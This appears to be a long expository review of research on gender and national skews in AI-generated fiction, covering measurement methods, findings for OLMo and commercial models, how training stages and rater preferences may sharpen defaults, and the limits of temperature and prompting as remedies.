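A model could make half of its doctors women and still describe the women as compassionate and the men as brilliant. Counting the women and men would not reveal this skew. To detect it, an auditor has to compare how the model describes each group across many texts.

Such differences are fairly easy to find, but deciding which ones matter is harder, especially for places, because life in Niger does differ from life in Norway.

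### Differences in wording

The usual method is to count words. Suppose "empathy" appears 60 times in 100,000 words about women and 30 times in 100,000 words about men. For a fairly rare word, the test statistic is approximately

z = log(rate among women / rate among men) / √(1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the two counts and the logarithm is natural. Here z is 0.69 / 0.22, or 3.1, which is above the usual threshold of 1.96. With counts of 6 and 3, the ratio would be the same but z would be only 1.0. Auditors usually also add a small amount to each count, based on how common the word is in some reference text, so that a word used twice for one group and never for the other doesn't look like an enormous difference.

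About 5% of words will pass the threshold by chance, or 200 in a vocabulary of 4,000. The formula also treats every appearance of a word as independent, but a biography that mentions yoga once often mentions it again. An auditor can check for both problems by shuffling the gender labels among the texts many times and counting how many words still pass.

Mickel and colleagues found that an earlier version of this method, from *Marked Personas*, flagged words such as "the" and "be". To prevent this, they added general English to the reference text and tuned the settings. They applied the method to personas and biographies whose prompts named only an occupation, and inferred each character's gender from pronouns and titles. They also generated a second set whose prompts named the gender.

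Women outnumbered men in the first set, where the prompt left gender out, but the models still described women and men in different words. The researchers took the words that distinguished women in this set and calculated how close in meaning each was to the nearest distinguishing word for requested women, and to the nearest one for requested men. They did the same for the words that distinguished men. In every occupation and model they could test, the words for each gender were closer to those used when the prompt requested that gender than to those used when it requested the other.

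Much of this similarity probably arises because models tend to give a name in the first sentence of a biography, and every later word depends on that name. Once the model has written "Maria", it is in nearly the same position as if the prompt had asked for a woman. Part of the similarity may also come from words that state the gender. The researchers removed pronouns before the comparison, but "woman" and "female" were still among the words that distinguished biographies of women.

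The last step is to judge which differences are harmful. Mickel and colleagues grouped the distinguishing words into 1,500 clusters and examined the 30 that were much more common for one gender and recurred across occupations in every model. Most were associated with women, including clusters containing "empathy", "yoga", "passion", "inspire", "awards" and "advocate". A cluster with "sports" and "basketball" was associated with men. The researchers compared these clusters with social science findings. They argue, for example, that stories of inspiring, award-winning women can suggest that individual effort is enough to overcome discrimination.

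That argument is reasonable, but this step depends heavily on interpretation. If the awards had gone mostly to men, a critic could have called that a stereotype too. Auditors are less likely to treat any difference they find as harmful if they write down which differences would count as harmful before looking at the words.

### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

Setting the word lists in advance is one way to do this. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) used published lists of words for agency (acting and achieving) and communion (relating to and caring for others), along with several narrower lists. They asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words and changed only the gender of the child who would hear them, the storyteller's role and the family's country of origin. After removing refusals and failures, they had 62,873 stories.

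The table gives the number of matching words per 1,000. The last column adjusts for differences between models, storytellers and countries.

| Word list | Stories for daughters | Stories for sons | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| High assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| High ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| High sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
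| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |

These differences are consistent but small. Based on the raw counts, a daughter's story has about 6.0 agency words on average and a son's about 6.5. A parent would be unlikely to notice this in a single story, but over a year of nightly stories, a son would hear roughly 180 more agency words than a daughter. When results are pooled over the models, stories for sons have more agency words and fewer communion words for all 12 storyteller roles and all 35 countries.

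Overall, the ratio of agency to communion words was 16% higher for sons than for daughters. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had the largest estimated difference, at about 49%. The word counts behind this difference varied by model. GPT-4.1 used about as many agency words for sons as for daughters but fewer communion words for sons, while Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and about the same number of communion words for both.

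Word counts don't fully capture what a story conveys. Three people read 50 matched pairs of stories and compared how much agency, communion and ability each conveyed. They agreed well with one another, but their judgments correlated with the word counts at 0.67 for communion, 0.25 for agency and only 0.04 for ability. The communion finding is therefore the best supported. The agency finding shows a difference in vocabulary, but there is only weak evidence that readers would see sons' stories as more active.

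The prompt specified the listener's gender but not the hero's. If the models made the hero a boy more often in stories for sons, the difference in vocabulary could come from the hero's gender rather than directly from the listener's. Muthukumarana and colleagues counted words for all characters together, so their results can't separate these explanations. An auditor could do so by comparing stories for daughters and sons in which the hero's gender is the same.

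### Hardship and local detail

For places, the closest equivalent is to keep the request the same and change the location. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2024) used requests such as "Write a story of a family from" followed by the name of a city, town or village. Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi collected over 300,000 responses from five models and compared the results for 190 countries. About two thirds of the responses were stories, and the rest were travel recommendations.

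Stories set in richer countries tended to mention more places. The correlation between a country's GDP per person and its average number of place names per story was 0.49 for GPT-4 and between 0.35 and 0.49 for the other models. Stories set in North America had about twice as many place names as those set in sub-Saharan Africa. Even at a correlation of 0.49, GDP per person accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between countries in a linear fit.

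The stories also differed in content, with hardship appearing in 20% of those from North America and 47% of those from sub-Saharan Africa. High-income countries had 60% fewer stories with hardship than low-income ones, and the correlation between hardship and GDP per person ranged from −0.38 to −0.54. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family. About 99% of all the stories expressed some joy, however, so those from poorer countries weren't bleak throughout.

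Both measures could exaggerate the gap. Standard software counted the place names, and it may recognize a suburb of Seattle more reliably than a village in Niger. It also counted invented places, because the researchers did not check whether the places existed. GPT-4 decided which stories showed hardship, so if it associates Niger with hardship, it may have labeled more of the Niger stories that way than a human reader would. Having people relabel a sample of stories with the place names hidden would show how large this effect is.

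### The same plot with different names

Generated stories about different countries can differ in their details but share much the same plot. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, with prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". In most of the 11,800 stories, someone who lives in or returns to a small town or village finds that people are losing touch with their traditions and brings the community together, often with a festival.

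Much of the variety comes from national symbols. The hero of a Ghanaian story revives traditional dances, and young women in the Norwegian stories wander into forests and meet spirits. Palestinian stories almost always include an olive tree. They also use the word "stand" unusually often, in phrases such as "stand firm" and "stand together", which acknowledge a conflict without describing much of it. Rettberg and Wigers suggest that the model portrays most countries as an outsider would. A Norwegian town's local newspaper, for example, would mention ferries, bridges and fish factories as well as the fjord.

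The prompt probably encouraged this. Anyone asked only for "a Norwegian story" is likely to write something recognizably Norwegian. Asking for a story about a dentist in Oslo would test more fairly whether the model can write about Norway without spirits and fjords. The claim about plots also rests mainly on close reading of stories from four countries, with samples from many others. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) points out that Rettberg and Wigers discuss only two Indian examples.

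In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to look for shared templates. They had five models write stories on 125 topics, such as honesty, for children of 193 nationalities, and trained the classifier to guess the nationality from the story. Its guesses were almost always right for GPT-4o mini's stories. They then hid the words most closely associated with each nationality, such as "Arjun" and "cricket" for India, until the classifier did no better than chance. They had to hide between 9% and 17% of the vocabulary, depending on the model.

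Hiding these words made the stories more alike. With the words visible, two GPT-4o mini stories on the same topic for different nationalities shared 1.6% of their four-word sequences on average, compared with 2.2% for two stories for the same nationality. With the words hidden, the figures rose to 2.1% and 2.5%. Hiding the same number of random words raised the similarity less. Some phrases appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, such as "There lived a young boy named" followed by a local name.

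The vocabulary percentages are weaker evidence because Bhatt and colleagues trained the classifier on complete stories and did not retrain it after hiding words. It may have failed because the easiest clues were gone, even if the plots still contained others. Stories for the same nationality remained slightly more similar to each other than to stories for different nationalities, so some national differences survived.

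The overlap of about 2% also rules out a literal template, where a model copies a text and swaps the names. If the stories share a plot, they mostly tell it in different words, and a comparison of four-word sequences can't detect that kind of similarity. Close reading can reveal a shared plot but covers few countries, so it complements counting, which covers every country but detects only repeated wording. Together, the two studies make a strong case that naming a nationality changes these models' stories less than the local names and foods suggest.

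Bhatt and colleagues also checked whether the national words matched known stereotypes. For GPT-4o mini, the matching words were offensive on average for 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia. But fewer than 2% of the words matched even for Australia, which had the highest rate. Some countries are probably on the list because of a single word, since three people rated each stereotype and the ten highest country scores are all multiples of one third, as the average of three ratings for one word would be.

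### Who gets rescued

A character's role in the plot can matter more than the words used to describe them. In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) searched the 500,000 stories about Americans that Shieh and colleagues had collected for characters with ties to other countries. In the half of the stories with characters of unequal power, the weaker character had a foreign nationality 8,919 times and the stronger one 145 times, a ratio of 61.5 to 1.

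The prompts explain much of that ratio. One of them specified "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need". Since the doctor is American, a foreigner can hardly appear except as the patient, unless the model makes the doctor, say, Italian-American. To find out whether models tend to put foreigners in weaker roles, an auditor would have to leave both characters' nationalities unspecified.

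The characters' roles are more informative. Nguyen and colleagues grouped countries whose characters had similar roles. The last column of the table converts their entropy figures into an effective number of roles, out of a possible 150.

| Countries | Most common role | Share of characters | Effective number of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee mentored by an American software developer | 59.3% | 7 |
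| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Patient of an American doctor | 57.5% | 7 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Patient of an American nurse | 50.5% | 8 |
| France, Germany, Japan, Brazil and ten others | Friend who learns a life skill from an American | 19.5% | 19 |
| China, Mexico, South Korea and four others | Student struggling in a foreign-language class | 17.7% | 25 |

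All of these characters are in the weaker position, but the Guatemalan characters are usually ill, while the French characters are more varied. In one story, an American cardiologist saves a girl in a makeshift clinic in rural Guatemala with equipment brought from the United States. Some countries had few characters (Guatemala had 144), so their exact shares are uncertain, but the contrast between groups is too large to be explained by small samples.

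In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano write 292,500 stories, giving the stronger role to a person from each of 195 countries. When that person was American, the weaker character was identified as foreign in 21 of 1,500 stories, or about one in 70, compared with about one in 1,900 for all other countries together.

The researchers conclude that changing models between the experiments made little difference, because the American rate of 1.4% was close to the 1.8% in the older stories. But the 1.8% is a share of all 500,000 stories, only half of which had a weaker character. Among that half, the rate was 3.6%, so the newer model may have produced fewer such characters than the older models.

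### Traits that go together

The studies so far each start with a group and a suspicion. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune and colleagues instead searched for any pair of traits that models put together unusually often. Since each prompt had fixed only one trait, they could measure each pairing by its lift:

lift = share of characters with trait B when the prompt names trait A / share of all characters with trait B

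If 5% of all characters worked in finance but 15% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3. The researchers kept pairs with a lift of at least 2 that also passed a significance test corrected for the number of comparisons. This left 1,580 associations across the 23 models and ten languages.

Many of the associations are unremarkable, such as the link between being a senior and being retired. To find the harmful ones, Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the UK, who each rated 50 associations on a five-point scale. About eight people rated each association, and the researchers counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. 15% of the associations met this threshold. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash.

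All 23 models tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts. Twelve linked Jewish characters with finance, and ten made high-income characters disproportionately Jewish. Even models with almost perfect scores on multiple-choice bias tests produced such patterns, and more capable models did not produce fewer of them.

The associations varied with the language of the prompt. English stories, for example, tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. About half the harmful associations a model produced appeared in no more than two languages. Chance could account for some of this variation. Each model wrote only 36 stories per named trait in each language, so a moderately strong association could easily pass the test in one language and narrowly miss it in another.

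The raters may also have missed stereotypes that a reader in India or Brazil would recognize, because all of them lived in the UK and about 90% were White. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a uniform panel because they expected people from opposing cultures to disagree, and they treat their counts as lower bounds.

The 23 models also rated the same associations. Their average ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.62, but the models rated stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income as less harmful than people did, and those about gender as slightly more harmful. A developer who relies on a model to screen for stereotypes would therefore tend to miss some of the kinds that models produce most, such as those about education and income.

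### Accurate picture or stereotype?

Much of this evidence may show the models describing the world as it is. People in low-income countries face more material hardship on average, so a model whose stories made life equally comfortable in Niger and Norway would be inaccurate. Nguyen and colleagues note that all four countries in the group whose people were treated by American nurses have seen major US military occupation in the past 75 years. The model may have learned from real history that American nurses treated people there.

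This reply can justify some difference, but not its size. For jobs or schooling, an auditor can check the size against statistics. If 30% of rural adults in a country were illiterate and 60% of a model's rural characters were, the model would be exaggerating a real pattern. Hardship has no such benchmark, because nobody knows what share of stories should depict it in a country where 30% of people are poor.

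A better test is to state the circumstances in the prompt. An auditor could ask for stories about a dentist with a secure income and no debts, first in Nairobi and then in Seattle, and compare how often hardship appears. If the 27-point gap between sub-Saharan Africa and North America shrank to 10 points, the 17-point drop would reflect the jobs and incomes the model gives people when the prompt doesn't specify them, and the auditor could compare those with statistics. Something other than money would have to explain the remaining 10 points.

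Lack of variety is also a problem, even when the text reflects a real difference in averages. Even if Nigerians were more likely than French people to need an American doctor, very few Nigerians are patients of one. Realistic text about Nigeria would also include its shopkeepers, accountants and star students.

*A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 personas from three models with human-authored ones, and found that the models emphasized racial markers and overused culturally coded language relative to the human writers. Because human writing can also contain stereotypes, this comparison doesn't show how accurate the personas are.

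People who know a place can judge accuracy and stereotype separately. For *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), 108 people from 71 parts of India read stories set in places they knew and marked passages that misrepresented those places. The categories came from earlier focus groups and surveys. One story from that earlier work had stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar selling chicken tikka, which is inaccurate because selling meat there would violate religious custom. Another described filter coffee as a staple of every South Indian household, which a reader called a stereotype because many people there prefer tea.

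An auditor can ask local readers to identify inaccuracies in individual stories, such as the chicken tikka, but has to count across many stories to establish a cliché. A family that drinks filter coffee is plausible, and becomes a cliché only when story after story includes one. The auditor can then compare how often filter coffee appears in the stories with a survey of what people actually drink.

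In *TALES*, 88% of the 540 stories had at least one misrepresentation, and the average was 5.4 per story of about 1,000 words. These figures include spelling mistakes and plot holes as well as cultural errors. Only one person read each story, and nobody marked human-written stories in the same way, so we can't tell from these figures whether models do worse than an Indian author writing about an unfamiliar region. *TALES* also turned the marked errors into factual questions, and the models answered 77% correctly in English and 60% in Indian languages. Many of the errors therefore concerned things the models could get right when asked directly.

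Le Jeune and colleagues asked raters in the UK whether each association was harmful and whether it was common in reality. Separating these questions is sensible, but the answers about frequency are only impressions, and people in the UK may know little about literacy in rural India. Statistics are a better source on frequency where they exist.

A pattern can also be both accurate and harmful. In all ten languages, models linked administrative support jobs with women, and the raters judged that association harmful, although women do hold most such jobs in many countries. Matching the statistics shows only that a model does not exaggerate the pattern. Whether a children's story should repeat it depends on what the story is for, and the same question arises when choosing a baseline for head counts.

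## Where the skew comes from

A skew can enter a model at any stage of training. To find the stage, a researcher compares the training text with the output of the base model that pretraining produces and of each later version, giving every version the same prompts. If women are 20% of the engineers in the training text, 15% in the base model's stories and 60% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning caused the increase. The big commercial developers don't release their training text, so most of the evidence comes from the Allen Institute's open OLMo models.

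The method has two weaknesses. A base model continues text instead of following instructions, so its prompts have to be worded differently, and the first comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the wording. Even without that problem, the method identifies only the training stage that introduced the skew. Learning which of the millions of examples in that stage mattered would require changing them and retraining the model, which none of the studies below did.

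### From web text to an early OLMo

A base model starts from random numbers, so whatever it associates with nurses comes from its training text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) tested whether word counts in that text predict what the model writes. They used Dolma, the three-trillion-token collection behind the first OLMo, sampling 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counting male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

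They then generated over 3 million texts with three versions of OLMo 7B. The base model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber", while the two later versions answered questions. The table shows how far women's share in each version's texts was above or below their share in Dolma, in percentage points.

| Sector | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
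| Cleaning | +3 | +11 | +29 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −13 | +19 | +37 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7 | +21 | +51 |
| Life and social science | −5 | +32 | +52 |
| Construction | −7 | +5 | +10 |
| Installation and repair | −14 | −3 | +7 |

The base model's shares correlated strongly with Dolma's, but women were even rarer in its texts than in Dolma. The final model overrepresented women in most occupations. An unsigned score would not have shown this reversal, because the average distance from an equal split was 0.25 for both Dolma and the final model.

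Thaler and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data may explain the first increase, since 39% of its gendered words were female, a more even balance than Dolma's. Their sector figures don't fit this well. In installation and repair, 52% of the gendered words in the fine-tuning data were female, yet the fine-tuned model wrote slightly fewer women there than Dolma had. Computing and mathematics was the most male sector in the fine-tuning data, at 72% male, yet women's share there rose by 18 points.

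Their explanation of the second increase is more promising, though still a conjecture. In the preference data, male words outnumbered female ones in both the accepted and the rejected answers, but the imbalance was smaller in the accepted ones (12.8% against 20.4%). Preference training raises the probability of accepted answers relative to rejected ones, so it could make women appear more often in the model's text even when both sets lean male.

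### Three stages of OLMo 3

Gadhia and colleagues measured how each stage of post-training changed the odds of a female character (the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man) in stories by a newer model, OLMo 3. They used the 9,600 stories whose prompts left the worker's gender open. With occupation, education and temperature held fixed, the odds were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The next table converts these ratios to percentages for four possible starting points.

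| Women in the base model's stories | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| 20% | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

Most of the change came with fine-tuning. The 95% intervals for the three ratios (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62) overlap so much that the two later increases could be due to chance. The first increase also coincides with the change in prompt format. The base model continued an unfinished text ending in "The carpenter is", while the later versions received an instruction.

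Occupation affected gender far more than training stage did. The odds that a profile described a woman were over a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter, and a university degree doubled the odds. Post-training therefore added women but left stereotypically male jobs mostly male, much as Chen and colleagues found in finished models.

Unlike the first OLMo, OLMo 3 already leaned female before any post-training. In nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues screened, its base model gave women a higher share than they have in US labor statistics. The two base models were trained on different text, but the prompts may also have contributed to the difference. Gadhia and colleagues told the model to fill in missing details and gave "name, gender, ethnicity" as examples, so they measured the mix of genders it produced when prompted to specify gender. Thaler and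 colleagues' openings didn't mention gender.

### What the tuning data can't yet rule out

To see whether the fine-tuning data explained the shift, Gadhia and colleagues counted gendered words in its 2.1 million examples. They found 7.7% more female words than male ones (2.41 million versus 2.24 million), but mentions of most of the 15 occupations leaned male. They conclude that the counts don't account for a doubling of the odds.

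The counts support that conclusion, but the data could still be the cause in ways the audit didn't cover. For occupations, the researchers classified the user's side of each conversation, whereas fine-tuning normally teaches a model to produce the responses. If users had asked for stories about male engineers and the responses had been about female ones, the researchers would have classified those conversations as male.

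The audit may also have missed a round of training. Gadhia and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as built directly on the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that it was built on another fine-tuned model, which had been trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If so, the ratio of 2.31 reflects the combined effect of two rounds of fine-tuning, and the audit examined the data for only the second.

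When the prompt stated the worker's gender, post-training made the content of stories about men more varied by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage. Stories about women gained 0.27 after fine-tuning and showed no clear gain after the later stages. The base model's stories had been more varied for women than for men, so training reversed the gap.

The rise in variety is surprising because Karouzos and colleagues, using a similar measure on 15 tasks, found that the same line of OLMo 3 models lost about two thirds of its variety. One possible explanation, which neither study tests, is that the base model repeated itself when given Gadhia and colleagues' long prompt at low temperatures, which would make any later version look varied by comparison.

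### Elias in the lighthouse

The best-documented default in recent model-written fiction is a small set of recurring words, not a gender. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 wrote 20,000 stories in response to five bare requests such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%.

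The lighthouse recurs across models more consistently than the character names do. Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories and hardly at all in Claude's, while GPT-5.4-Mini favors Mara and OLMo favors Elara.

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of these words in 2,700 contemporary novels and in OLMo 3's training data. The table gives occurrences per million words. It uses OLMo's stories because only OLMo's training data is public.

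| Word | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data | OLMo's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels, so those stories are a likely source. But OLMo wrote "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as often as the word appeared in those stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories, or 3.9%, contained any of the 11 words. That share rose from 3.0% in the fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data, so the later stages may have had more influence than their size suggests.

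Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, so the lighthouse keepers remain. This avoidance can't be the whole explanation, because to get from 3.9% to 88.3% a model would have to drop more than 99% of the other stories, many of which are harmless generic fiction.

The 3.9% may also be the wrong comparison. A model learns which text follows which request. Three quarters of the post-training stories come from collections based on real ChatGPT conversations, where people often ask for something specific, such as fan fiction about a cartoon. The study doesn't report how many replies to a bare "write a story" feature a lighthouse. If most of them do, a few hundred examples might be enough to teach the model that default.

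The link between data and defaults is even weaker for real places. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label cultural content, such as festivals or local customs, in 5.6 million training examples. They found such content in 65% of a multilingual web collection but only 12% of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and under 1% of a set of reasoning problems. A model may therefore see little about most countries after pretraining.

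These percentages probably exaggerate the decline. The researchers labeled whole web documents but only the prompts in the post-training data, and a long document has more room to mention a festival. They sampled 80 languages almost equally, so only 12% of the web documents were in English. They examined only the training data and did not check where the models' stories were set.

### How raters can sharpen a skew

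Preference training could strengthen a default, even if nobody wanted it to, if raters comparing pairs of responses slightly favor the more familiar one. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and works out its effect on a model.

Let p₀ be a response's probability before preference training. The reward it earns from the raters is

reward = quality + α × log p₀

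where α is the strength of their taste for the familiar. Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence of the new model from the original. At the best solution, moving a little probability from response B to response A must bring no further gain, so the extra reward has to equal the extra penalty:

reward(A) − reward(B) = β × [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))]

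Rearranging gives

p(A)/p(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) × exp((reward(A) − reward(B))/β)

If A and B are equally good, their rewards differ only by α × log(p₀(A)/p₀(B)), and the result simplifies to

p(A)/p(B) = (p₀(A)/p₀(B))^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

The new shares are proportional to the old ones raised to the power γ. If α is twice β, γ is 3. A 60/40 split has a ratio of 1.5, which becomes 1.5³, or about 3.4, so the new split is about 77/23. Lowering the temperature to a third has the same effect, but this change is built into the model and remains at every temperature setting.

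When there are many options, one with a small share can come to dominate if it is more common than each of the others. Suppose 2% of stories are set in a lighthouse and 98 other settings have 1% each. Raising these shares to the power 3 and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives the lighthouse 8% of the stories. Using the power 10 instead gives it 91%.

The evidence for typicality bias comes from 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. The response with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

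These estimates are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its strength. The researchers estimated α from the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole response, which for a 200-token story is 200 times that average. Their α of 0.57 would therefore be equivalent to about 0.003 in the formula. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the power would be 1.03, which would leave a 60/40 split almost unchanged. Using 0.57 directly would give a power of 6.7.

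The names in OLMo's stories provide a rough check. In the post-training fiction, Elara is 2.0 times as common as Elias, and Elias is 2.4 times as common as Mara. In OLMo's stories, the ratios are 7.4 and 10.5. Raising the post-training ratios to a power of about 2.7 gives roughly these values. But three names are too few for a strong test, and the professions don't fit at all, since "mayor" is nearly three times as common as "keeper" in the post-training fiction and less than half as common in OLMo's stories.

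### What sharpening leaves unexplained

Applied to two shares, the formula can only enlarge the majority, so it can't explain why women went from a minority to a majority in several sectors between the first OLMo's base model and its final version. It also doesn't fit the sectors where men stayed ahead. In installation and repair, women were a minority after fine-tuning. Under the formula, preference training should have reduced their share, but it rose by about 10 points.

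Training can turn a majority into a minority if the likeliest single story is about the smaller group, because it sharpens the probabilities of whole texts rather than of genders. Suppose a model can write only eight stories. Six are about women and have a probability of 10% each, and two are about men, with probabilities of 25% and 15%. Women are the main characters 60% of the time. If each probability is raised to the power of 3 and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%, women's share falls to 24%. Nobody has shown that this kind of reversal happened with women in practice.

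A difference in reward can produce a reversal more simply. If women start at 30% and their stories earn 0.2 more reward on average, then with β at 0.1 their odds rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, and their share reaches 76%. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes the concentration of outputs to raters' preference for the familiar, but *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that common settings, such as a weak penalty, already make a concentrated distribution the goal of training.

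In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 16 reward models, which learn from raters' choices and then score a model's responses during training. When sentences about workers differed only in the worker's gender, six reward models tended to score the male version higher, four tended to score the female version higher, and six showed no clear preference. On a separate test, 12 of the 16 favored sentences that matched gender stereotypes, and none favored sentences that contradicted them.

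That makes a general preference for women an unlikely explanation, although commercial developers' reward models aren't public and might differ. The preference for stereotypes could help explain why the order of occupations survives training, and so could the original skew. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives a formula for two responses that multiplies the original odds by the raters' odds to get the final odds. If 99% of a model's carpenters are men and raters prefer the story about a woman 60% of the time, 98.5% of the carpenters are still men after training.

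Raters can't be responsible for concentration that appears before preference training begins. Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version of OLMo 3 lost 62% of the base model's variety in fine-tuning and only another 4% in preference training. They attribute this to fine-tuning data from only two teacher models, although they didn't test this by retraining with more teachers. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can also produce more varied text than the human writing they should match, depending on the model and dataset.

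### Did developers tune for more women?

A popular explanation for the excess of women is that developers overcorrected an old bias. Gadhia and colleagues cite *JobFair*, a 2024 test in which models ranking résumés favored women, as a sign that post-training can overcompensate. Le Jeune and colleagues make a similar guess about the many Latin American characters in English stories. The idea is plausible, since Google acknowledged tuning Gemini's image generator to show a range of people.

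For text, however, the evidence is circumstantial. The OLMo studies show that women's share rises during post-training. Deliberate tuning would produce that rise, but so would accepted answers that happen to have a smaller share of men, or fine-tuning on text from other models that already overrepresented women. Fine-tuning on other models' text might also explain why models from different companies lean the same way, since OLMo 3's fine-tuning data includes text from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

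An experiment could separate these explanations. A researcher would fine-tune three copies of one open base model: the first on the published data, the second on the same data without any examples written to promote diversity, and the third on the same data with the gender of every fictional character in the responses swapped. If the second copy wrote as many female characters as the first, deliberate tuning at that stage would not be the cause of the skew. If the third wrote mostly male characters, the skew would come from the characters in the fine-tuning data.

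## Changing the distribution

Suppose a developer wants half the nurses in a model's stories to be men. The model writes each story without access to the others, so it can't adjust for the nurses it has already written. If it follows the same fixed rule every time, the share of men will be 0% or 100%. To get 50%, the developer needs each request to have a 50% chance of producing a male nurse, so either the model's choice of words or a draw by other software has to be random. A system that kept a count across requests could alternate between men and women instead.

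Fixed rules that differ between prompts don't solve the problem. If the model made every hospital nurse a woman and every school nurse a man, the overall split might be even, but everyone who asked for a hospital nurse would still get a woman.

### Raising the temperature

The easiest remedy is to raise the temperature. If one token determines a nurse's gender and the model makes the nurse a woman 90% of the time at temperature 1, it will do so 75% of the time at temperature 2.

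Raising the temperature works only if the model already gives the alternative a reasonable probability. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. On some tasks of this kind, the top answer's raw score was more than 14 points above the runner-up's. Turning a 14-point gap into a 70/30 split takes a temperature of 14 / ln(70/30), or about 17. The highest setting available was 2, at which the second answer would still appear only about once in 1,100 draws. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, also found that models' answers to open-ended requests stayed similar at high temperatures.

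Adjusting the temperature also can't produce a chosen distribution. Raising it moves every choice toward an even split, so it can't increase the share of women among engineers from 30% to 60%, and it makes wrong words more likely along with unusual ones.

### Asking for variety in the prompt

In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) tried to control the output distributions of four small open models by stating the target shares in the prompt, but the average error went up for all four.

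When Jang and colleagues reversed the instruction to 30% A and 70% B, GPT-4o switched from A to B. It gave the likelier answer, which is sensible for a single request but doesn't match the distribution. They also tried six rewordings and a step-by-step sampling procedure. Over five target distributions, the average total variation distance was 0.52 with the plain instruction and 0.43 with the best alternative.

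Having the model draw its own random number fails because its draws are also skewed. GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time.

Varying the prompt at random works better than asking for variety. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer survey questions as 100 different people, and randomly changed the order of the options, the wording of the question and where the person's description appeared. The average distance from real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. On open-ended survey tasks with four other models, paraphrasing the prompt raised the entropy of the answers by about 1.4 bits, while changing only spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. But a developer can't know in advance which groups a set of paraphrases will favor.

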